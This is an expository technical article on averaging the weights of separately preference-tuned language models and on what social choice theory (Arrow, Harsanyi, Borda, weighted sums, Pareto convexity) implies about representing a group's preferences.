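# Averaging the weights of separately trained models to represent a group's preferences

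## What is averaged, and what the average is meant to represent

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. A network stores what it has learned in a long list of numbers, its weights. If several networks share an architecture, their lists have the same length and order, so one can average the first number in each, then the second, and so on. Since 2023 researchers have applied this to language models adapted in separate training runs to different preferences, with one run per user, per group, or per quality such as brevity or accuracy. The average is a single model that takes no more computation to run than any one of them. It may or may not represent what the people behind those preferences want as a group.

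A developer can take two groups of users into account in several ways, each of which produces a different assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from people's judgments, contrasts two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and a rest. Suppose about half the users always want the blunt style and the rest always want the warm one. The developer of a single assistant could have it give a mildly sympathetic answer every time, alternate between the styles, follow whichever group is slightly larger, or choose whatever leaves the less satisfied group best off.

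*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared real users' individual rankings of language models with the ranking averaged over all users. The correlation averaged 0.04 under one scoring method, with 57% of users near zero or below, and 0.43 under another. The two figures differ too much to rely heavily on either, but under both methods the overall ranking is not a good substitute for a particular user's.

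### Training a model on one reward

For present purposes a language model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. To change the policy, developers need a reward: a number that scores a response. They usually get it from choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that account for their picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

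$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

If we pool the choices of both groups of users, half the annotators pick the blunt answer and half the warm one, so the best-fitting difference in score is zero. The reward model then scores the two answers equally, even though every annotator preferred one of them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. One response is to keep a separate reward for each group and combine the groups' preferences later.

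Given a reward, training pushes the policy towards responses that score well, but with a restraint. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases it without limit will exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model from which the training began. Writing π for the policy, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

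The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact form of the best policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

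Suppose the reference model gives only the blunt or the warm answer, with equal probability, and the warm answer's reward is one point higher. The trained policy then gives the warm answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.2. How much two separately trained models differ therefore depends on β as well as on what their users want.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a model without changing its large weight matrices. It freezes each such matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000, less than one per cent as many, which makes it easier to train and store many variants of one model. Averaging the weights of these variants means averaging the products $BA$. Averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately and then multiplying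 generally gives a different matrix.

### From one training per compromise to one per reward

The obvious way to serve both groups is linear scalarisation, which trains a single model on a weighted sum of the two rewards, such as half the "warm" reward plus half the "blunt" one. This is direct training, which papers often label MORL or MORLHF, for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The training reward is $\sum_i \mu_i r_i$, where the preference weights $\mu_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most work on several objectives still reduces the rewards to one number, by a fixed weighted sum or a more elaborate formula.

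Direct training takes a lot of compute because each choice of μ needs its own run. If the reward weights vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards allow 11 weightings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. A coarser grid is risky because a small change in the reward weights can change the best policy considerably. The developer also has to choose μ before training, when nobody may know how users balance the rewards, and has to retrain if that balance shifts. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) likewise calls it impractical to retrain diffusion models for every weighting.

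In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed training a separate model for each reward and then combining the models' weights.

1. Start from one reference model, which has already gone through general pre-training and, for language tasks, instruction tuning.
2. Make a copy for each reward and fine-tune each copy on its reward alone, with everything else in the procedure unchanged. This gives the ingredient models, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$.
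3. Average their weights with mixing coefficients λ, non-negative and summing to one, to get a model with weights $\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$.
4. Choose λ afterwards. One can try a number of settings on validation prompts and keep the one that scores best on the user's own reward, or simply copy the preference weights and set λ = μ.

The fourth step requires running candidate models on some prompts, but no training. An equivalent way to compute the average is to subtract the reference model's weights from each ingredient model's weights, which gives one update vector per ingredient, and then add the λ-weighted sum of these vectors to the reference model's weights. With λ at one half in the running example, the assistant gets half of the weight change that made one copy warm and half of the weight change that made the other blunt.

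The name "rewarded soups" echoes "model soups", an earlier method that averages models trained for the same goal with different settings, to steady their performance. Rewarded soups average models trained for different goals. The method remains a standard point of comparison, and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) tests a new technique against both it and direct training. Developers of large models also average weights, but mostly to combine skills, and few people object to a model that can both write code and translate. Lambert describes companies that train specialised models and merge them into one that can handle many tasks, with Cohere's Command A as an example. More recently, several have turned to distillation, in which a single model is trained to imitate the specialists.

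### Why a straight line might work

Averaging networks' weights differs from averaging their behaviour, even when the networks behave identically. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks could be useless. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) cites the case of a network whose internal units are shuffled along with their connections. The shuffled network computes exactly the same function as the original, but performance usually collapses on the straight line between their weights.

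Averaging is plausible because of linear mode connectivity, the finding that under some conditions performance does not collapse along the straight line between two trained networks' weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) gave the usual definition in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The "error barrier" is the highest error anywhere on that line minus the mean of the errors at its two ends. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is about zero, which in practice meant under two percentage points. The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in the random order and distortion of the training images. When the two copies were trained separately from the random starting point, all but the smallest network failed the test, and error in the middle of the line rose to the level of guessing. They passed if they shared an initial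 period of training, which was 3% of the total for one network and 20% for a larger one.

This is why the models must share a starting point. Fine-tuning begins from a model that is already far along in training, and the copies stay close to it. But the classifiers in that experiment were all learning the same task, while ingredient models are trained on different, sometimes opposite, rewards. Rame and colleagues therefore needed further assumptions, which they stated as two working hypotheses.

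Write $R_k(\theta)$ for the average reward $k$ that a model with weights θ earns. The first hypothesis extends linear mode connectivity to many rewards:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i) \quad \text{for every reward } k \text{ and every } \lambda$$

In words, every reward at every point on the line is at least the interpolation of its values at the ends. (With more than two ingredient models, the line becomes a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart.) Suppose the warm model scores 0.9 on the warm reward and 0.3 on the blunt one, and the blunt model scores the reverse. The even average must then score at least 0.6 on both. This is a modest requirement, because a developer could get exactly 0.6 on both without averaging weights, by tossing a coin to decide which model handles each request. So the first hypothesis is that the averaged model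 does no worse, on any reward, than a lottery over its ingredients.

The second hypothesis asks for much more. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes at which no reward can go up without another going down. Formally, θ is on the front if no available θ′ does at least as well on every reward and better on one. The hypothesis is that the set of averaged models

$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

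covers this front: for every combination of rewards on the front, some choice of λ gives a model that attains it. If direct training could reach 0.8 on both rewards in the example, an average that scored 0.65 on both would satisfy the first hypothesis at that point and still be a poor compromise.

If the second hypothesis holds, then for any preference weights μ there is some λ whose averaged model is the best available for that weighted sum. The hypothesis does not imply that λ equals μ, so that convenient guess needs its own support. Testing is also difficult because nobody knows the true Pareto front of a language model. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front relative to what a given training procedure can reach, and compare averaged models with directly trained ones under the same settings. Because a directly trained model can itself fall short of the best, matching it is weaker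 evidence than reaching the true front. They present experiments supporting both hypotheses, and proofs under simplifying assumptions.

### Objectives, tastes and people

The algebra is the same whatever the rewards represent, but the criterion for success depends on what they represent. In one of the summarisation tasks of Rame and colleagues, one reward measures how complete a news summary is and the other how faithful it is to the article. Most readers want both, and the two objectives conflict only because a short summary has limited room. A single reader can judge from the result whether the balance is right.

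In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) averaged models trained for personal preferences rather than for different objectives. They used three pairs of opposed preferences: answers for a schoolchild or a doctoral student, concise or very informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly manner. They trained one model for each of the six preferences. Each of eight simulated users takes one side of each pair, for instance simple, informative and friendly, and receives the average of the three corresponding models. The main attraction of the method is that the number of models to train grows much more slowly than the number of possible users. Ten pairs would give 1,024 users but require only 20 trained models.

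The paper motivates its method with people who disagree, some wanting concise and unpretentious answers and others wanting informative and polite ones. But the method never averages the concise model with the informative one. Each average serves one person whose tastes are compatible with each other, and someone with the opposite tastes gets a different average. This personalisation can work perfectly and still leave open what to do when both people must share one model.

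When the people being averaged conflict, as the blunt and the warm users do, the preference weights describe how much each person counts rather than how much somebody cares about each quality. No single reader can confirm that the balance is right, because the two groups will judge the same answer differently. It is also not settled that the group should get one balanced answer. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three possible targets for a model: laying out the range of views people hold, following whichever view a user specifies, or giving each answer as often as the population would. They also warn that predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

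### Three questions for the evidence

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, describes alignment from human feedback as a sequence of design choices in which developers elicit judgments, aggregate them into a model, extend that model to new cases and turn it into behaviour. Direct training combines rewards before the behaviour exists, whereas weight averaging combines the parameters of models that have already been trained. Nobody can read off from those parameters how a given mixing weight λ affects a given answer. Anyone who claims that the averaged model represents a group then has to answer three questions.

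Averaging model weights does not settle which aggregate the group wants. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend one option to two users, distinguishes between the ability to carry out a rule, the choice of the rule, and the authority to make that choice. Rewarded soups leave the mixing coefficient λ open until after training, which can give a single user welcome control, but someone still has to set it for a group.

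Direct training and rewarded soups both target a weighted sum of rewards, which may not be able to express that aggregate. Rame and colleagues concede that such a sum cannot capture every kind of human preference. If no choice of the reward weights μ describes what the group wants, an average that matches direct training perfectly will still fail to represent the group's preferences.

The two working hypotheses concern only whether averaged weights reproduce the weighted sum, so that the averaged model behaves as a directly trained model would.

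## What social choice theory says about combining users' preferences

Social choice theory is the branch of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective preference. A weighted sum of rewards is one way to do this, and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether it is the right one. Much of that argument depends on whether a procedure uses only each person's ranking of the options or also how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

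If 60% of users rank three responses to a prompt in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins every head-to-head vote, because the majority prefers it to both B and C. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each response two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Under this rule, B wins with an average of 1.4 points, against 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C, because nobody ranks B last.

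The two cases below add utilities, numbers that measure how good each response is for a user. Both cases fit the rankings above, and the totals weight each group by its size.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Case 1: weighted sum** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.20** |
| Case 2: the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
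| **Case 2: weighted sum** | **0.60** | **0.46** | **0.36** |

In the first case the weighted sum picks B, because the majority loses almost nothing by getting its second choice. In the second case it picks A, even though the rankings are the same.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives them as follows:

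- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any rankings that people might hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle with A above B, B above C and C above A.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
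- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

With three or more options, any procedure that meets the first four conditions has a dictator (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Arrow impossibility theorem*).

Familiar procedures each break at least one condition. Majority voting on every pair can produce a cycle. If a third of users rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the 60–40 example, B beats A on points, but if C is removed, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

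The theorem applies only to procedures that must handle every possible set of rankings, so it does not imply that every actual group will run into a problem. In the 60–40 example, majority voting ranks the responses A, B, C without difficulty. The theorem is also limited to procedures whose only input is rankings. A weighted sum uses utilities instead, and with positive weights it satisfies close counterparts of all five conditions. For instance, the order of A and B in the table does not depend on anybody's utility for C. However, a weighted sum requires different people's utilities to be on a common scale.

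Training a reward model also differs from holding an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts voters, who usually rank a fixed list of candidates, with annotators, who each see a few pairs from an unlimited supply of possible responses. The resulting reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. Some classical conditions, such as the requirement that an option ranked first by a majority should win, have no clear equivalent in this setting. Dai and Fleisig also caution against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is unworkable, because which conditions are worth having depends on the decision.

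### Harsanyi's theorem and the comparison of utilities

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the main argument for a weighted sum. It starts from preferences over lotteries, which suits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses. Each person's preferences must satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The person must rank all lotteries consistently, the preferences must not change abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and a preference between two lotteries must stay the same when both are mixed with the same third one. Anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

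Harsanyi then asked the same of society's preferences, and added Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. It follows that the social value of a lottery $p$ has the form

$$W(p) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(p) + c$$

where $u_i(p)$ is person $i$'s expected utility, the $w_i$ are weights and $c$ is a constant. The proof is short in outline. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give everyone the same utilities have the same social value, so social value depends only on the list of individual utilities. Now toss a fair coin between any two lotteries. Everyone's expected utility lands halfway between its two values, and social value must land halfway as well. Applied to mixtures in any proportion, this forces social value to be a weighted sum plus a constant. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social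 Choice Structure of Alignment*, rely on the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when combining users' utilities.

Pareto indifference alone does not guarantee positive weights. A social preference that exactly reversed one person's would still satisfy it, so ruling out negative weights requires a stronger condition that applies when people do have a preference.

One can also reject the expected-utility axioms for society while accepting them for individuals. Suppose one user gets utility 1 from blunt answers and 0 from warm ones, another gets the reverse, and both have the same weight. Always answering bluntly and tossing a coin before each answer both score 0.5, so the weighted sum rates them equally, but many people would find the coin fairer. The same indifference can arise without a lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response worth 2 to everyone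 with a response worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, favours the first. A critic may also deny that expected-utility numbers, which summarise how a person chooses between gambles, measure how much good an outcome does.

The longest-running dispute is over whether anyone can compare utilities between people. If a utility function describes someone's choices, so does the same function multiplied by ten. Harsanyi's theorem gives no way to choose between them, because a smaller weight can always cancel a larger scale. In Case 2 of the table, multiplying the minority's utilities by 1.5 raises B's total from 0.46 to 0.66, above A's 0.60. The change doesn't affect what any minority user would choose, even among gambles, so the theorem is compatible with either A or B winning.

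Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could confirm a comparison between two people's satisfactions. Harsanyi held that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place. Both may be right, since people cannot avoid these comparisons in practice, but making them requires a judgment that cannot be derived from data.

A developer might try to avoid the judgment with a convention, such as rescaling everyone's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, as in the table. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but the low-income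 minority badly needs the information. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing it and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, so the assistant should mention the grant. After rescaling, the averages are 0.8 for leaving it out and 0.2 for mentioning it. Rescaling has removed the difference in need that justified mentioning the grant. Without rescaling, however, the people with the most extreme preferences can control the result, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

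### Pooled comparisons produce a Borda ranking

Developers rarely have users' utilities, only their comparisons, and they usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons at once. In an idealised setting, this is equivalent to a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this equivalence for training from human feedback, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

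The idealisation assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$, and σ for the function in the Bradley–Terry formula that converts a difference in scores into a probability. At the best fit, adjusting a single score can no longer improve the match to the data. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

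$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a random draw from the responses used for comparison. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its average rate of winning. (Counting points by place gives the same order when all responses are equally common, since a response earns one point for each rival it beats.) The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts, and it is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

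In the 60–40 example, with the three pairs compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C. These rewards imply that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, but only 40% of users prefer B to A. The mismatch arises because B's single reward must also account for every user preferring B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head.

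How developers prepare the data can change the voting rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with a single majority label. A reward model fitted to those labels follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins, so A would rank first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains a policy on the comparisons themselves, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it still orders responses by Borda score. With or without a reward model, the order describes how much training raises each response's probability relative to the reference model. A response with a high Borda score can remain rare if the reference model hardly ever produces it.

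The Borda score of a response also depends on which responses it is compared with, and how often. If A and B appear equally often among the responses used for comparison, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of them. With less of C, A comes first, even though no user's preferences have changed. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C would therefore help B.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew opinion surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer option in each political group, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed in 306 questions, and its top choice changed in 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from an even spread was enough. The rewards came from a model of how people choose, so these results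 are estimates of sensitivity, not observed failures, but they suggest that the problem can occur without contrived preferences.

Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda. If the 60% claim to rank the responses A, C, B, their true favourite, A, wins with 1.2 points, and B falls to 0.8.

Whether Borda's tendency to favor compromises is a fault depends on the aim. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 4/3 and the medium one averages 1, but Borda ranks the medium one first, which they call "mediocrity promotion". However, the medium summary is the only one that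 every type values above zero, so a developer who applied the max-min rule would choose it too.

A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so it cannot adjust each score freely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves that, for some populations, fitting a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features ranks two responses the wrong way round even though everyone prefers the same one. This failure, which is hard to defend on any view, happens because getting the unanimous comparison wrong lets the model fit the others better. The proof shows that such populations exist but does not estimate how common they are.

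### What anonymous comparisons leave out

In general, no method can recover the average reward from the same pooled data, because comparisons compress strong preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer with a four-point lead wins 98% of the time, against 73% for a one-point lead. If about 68% of users prefer the warm answer by one point and the other 32% prefer the blunt answer by four, comparisons split evenly, but the average reward favours the blunt answer by 0.62. If the preferences are reversed, comparisons still split evenly, but the average favours the warm answer. With one comparison from each unidentified user, the two populations produce identical data however many users take part.

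Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for users who always pick the response they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of how reward differences translate into choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified one case in which the pooled ranking matches the average, when users' departures from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for each response. The mismatch arises when disagreement concentrates on particular responses, as with the Pell Grant.

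Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad the loss can get. They defined a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number η sets how sharply choices respond to them: a user whose utilities for two responses differ by $d$ picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

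$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At η = 5 this lower bound is about 2.5, so for some populations no method delivers more than about 40% of the achievable average. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, the distortion of the usual pooled reward model is at least about η for large η and grows no faster than η². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in η. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its pairwise comparisons against any other policy, comes close to the lower bound with or without the limit.

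These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on their anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. Keeping only the labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The gain from knowing who disagrees was therefore modest, although three artificial preferences about length are a mild test.

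Several answers from the same person reveal more than one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous binary choices reveal only which option a population favors on balance. Repeated choices by the same annotators reveal how much of the disagreement persists, and an option to abstain shows how many have no clear preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, for some models with linear user rewards, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then optimize for any welfare function, not only the average.

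*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times users must repeat comparisons to rank language models by average utility without such structure, when each user's preferences may differ by task. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The obvious method estimates each user's utilities on each task, forces the estimates into the permitted range, and averages them. The number of repeated comparisons it needs for the same user and task grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Better estimators need a number proportional to the logarithm of 1/Δ, and no method can improve on that rate. However, LM Arena, a public site where users compare models, had collected fewer than three votes per user in the January 2024 dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite. Their analysis also treats repeated answers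 as independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer.

### One reward per user

Training separately for each user avoids the pooling problem if each user supplies enough comparisons. Gölz and colleagues note that many noisy comparisons by one person recover that person's utilities up to a constant shift. In the table, the majority's preference for A over B is weak in Case 1 and strong in Case 2. If users choose with Bradley–Terry noise at η = 5, a majority user picks A over B 62% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so that user's repeated choices distinguish the two cases, while the pooled rankings do not. This works only because people are inconsistent. If each user always picked the response they ranked higher, even unlimited data about one person would reveal only a ranking.

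The unknown shift doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, because it adds the same constant to every response's total. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) centres every user's scores at zero, which leaves both the individual and the combined rankings unchanged. The shift can change the result under some other rules, such as max-min, which picks the response that gives the worse-off user the highest reward. Suppose one user's rewards for the blunt and warm answers are 1 and 0, and another's are 0 and 1. The worse-off user gets 0 either way, so the answers tie. Adding 10 to the first user's rewards changes none of that user's choices, but the second user is now worse off under both answers, so the max-min rule picks the warm one.

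Shirali and colleagues use this observation to derive a second argument for weighted sums. They require an aggregation rule to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choice data. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this requirement. The argument excludes max-min and Nash welfare without relying on Harsanyi's axioms about society. But it shows only that those rules need information beyond comparisons, such as a common zero point, so it doesn't exclude them when a developer has that information.

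A common scale is harder to get than a common zero. Fitting the same Bradley–Terry formula to each user puts their rewards on one numerical scale, but that scale measures how consistently they choose. A user who picks the blunt answer 95% of the time gets a reward difference of about 2.9, and a user who picks the warm answer 73% of the time gets a difference of 1. The first user may care nearly three times as much, or may just read more carefully. Aiyer and Shao avoid this ambiguity by assuming that every user has the same known noise level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops that assumption in a related model and shows that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. It sets the scale with extra labels that record whether a response clears each of two thresholds. These labels would make rewards comparable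 across users only if different people meant the same thing by the thresholds.

Shirali and colleagues recommend training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the predicted rewards, relabelling the comparisons with the result and then training one policy on them. This targets the average reward directly but requires training and storing several reward models. Weight averaging combines the users one step later, after a separate policy has been trained for each. Both methods avoid mixing one user's strong preferences with another's mild ones before someone has chosen how to combine them. However, if an ingredient model represents a group and its reward model is trained on that group's pooled comparisons, the Borda problem still occurs within that group.

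Training models separately does not determine the preference weights. Equal weights give people an equal say only if their rewards are on a comparable scale, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might deliberately give disadvantaged people more weight. Nor does separate training settle whether the group should maximise a weighted sum at all. A developer with separate models could apply the max-min rule, let users vote on the mixing coefficients, or pool the models' probability distributions instead. Shirali and colleagues regard the trained policy as a tool for making decisions and do not want anyone to treat it as a statement of what its users collectively prefer, even where the average reward is the right target and the estimates are sound.

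## Which compromises a weighted sum of rewards can and cannot reach

If a model can randomise between responses, as language models normally do, it is mostly false that some good compromises are out of reach of a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Many papers on training language models for several objectives make this claim, which is true if the developer must pick one outcome from a fixed list.

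### The supporting line

With two rewards, each available outcome can be plotted as a point, with the first reward on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. For preference weights μ and 1 − μ, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on μ. Sliding this line outwards at a fixed slope increases the weighted sum, and the last available point it touches is the optimum. There it is a supporting line, meaning that it touches the set of available points and has the whole set on one side. Changing μ tilts the line, so maximising a weighted sum can reach a point only if a supporting line with non-negative weights touches the set there.

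Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained geometrically why weighted sums find points from all parts of the Pareto front only when the front is convex. For rewards, a convex front bulges outwards, and papers call a front with a dent concave or non-convex. A weighted sum cannot select a point inside a dent, because every line through that point has other available points beyond it.

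Suppose the first reward represents users who like blunt answers and the second represents users who like warm ones. The blunt answer scores (1, 0), the warm answer (0, 1), and a noncommittal answer (0.4, 0.4). The noncommittal answer is on the Pareto front of this list because each of the others is worse for one group. With weight μ on the first reward and 1 − μ on the second, the three weighted sums are μ, 1 − μ and 0.4. The larger of μ and 1 − μ is always at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the noncommittal answer. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), every μ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

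However, the developer could also toss a coin to choose between the blunt and the warm answer. Each group's expected reward would then be 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 it gets from the noncommittal answer. If random choice is allowed, the noncommittal answer is therefore no longer on the front, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

### Why randomising removes the dents

The same reasoning works for any number of responses and rewards. The expected reward of a policy π on objective $k$ is a sum over the possible responses $y$:

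$$R_k(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r_k(y)$$

A policy's expected reward is linear in its probabilities, so a policy that averages two others' probabilities earns the average of their expected rewards, as a lottery over the two models does. Every point on the straight line between two attainable outcomes is therefore attainable too, which means the set of attainable outcomes is convex.

If an outcome $v$ is Pareto-optimal, no policy attains an outcome that beats it on every reward. The outcomes that would beat it form a convex region above and to the right of $v$. The attainable set is also convex and does not overlap this region, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a straight line (or, with more than two rewards, a hyperplane) separates the two. The line passes through $v$, and the coefficients in its equation are the reward weights. None of them can be negative, because the region of better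 outcomes extends without limit in the direction of each reward. So $v$ maximises the weighted sum with those weights, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weighted sum.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards is Pareto-optimal if every weight is strictly positive. If a reward has zero weight, the policy may not be Pareto-optimal, because it may miss chances to raise that reward without lowering the others.

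The argument above treats a whole response as one choice. In most reinforcement learning, an agent makes many choices in sequence, and averaging its probabilities at each step does not simply average the expected rewards. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the attainable set is still convex when there are finitely many states and actions and policies may randomise. According to them, researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular, which was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums miss some of the best policies. For a language model, the sequential setting adds no difficulty in principle, because token-by-token probabilities that depend on all the earlier tokens can reproduce any distribution over whole responses.

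The KL penalty preserves the result. Give each objective its own penalised score:

$$J_k(\pi) = R_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A mixture of two policies has a KL divergence no greater than the average of their divergences, weighted by the mixing proportions. Each $J_k$ is therefore concave, meaning the mixture's score is at least the same weighted average of the two policies' scores. The line-drawing argument works once we add to the attainable set every outcome that is worse than an attainable one. Since the preference weights sum to one, the weighted sum of the $J_k$ is the weighted sum of rewards minus a single KL penalty, which is what direct training maximises. With an unrestricted policy and perfect optimisation, direct training can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off between the penalised scores.

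The penalty also makes it practical to select a mixture of answers. Without it, μ = 0.5 leaves the blunt answer, the warm answer and every mixture of the two tied, and a slightly larger μ selects the blunt answer every time. Lu, Herman and Yu explain that almost all weights select such extremes, and that the exact weights that permit a mixture do not determine which one training will produce. They add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Each weighting then has a single best outcome, which changes continuously with the weights. In four simulated robot tasks, the resulting algorithm outperformed earlier ones based on weighted sums. In the one task where they varied the strength of the term, making it too strong reduced performance.

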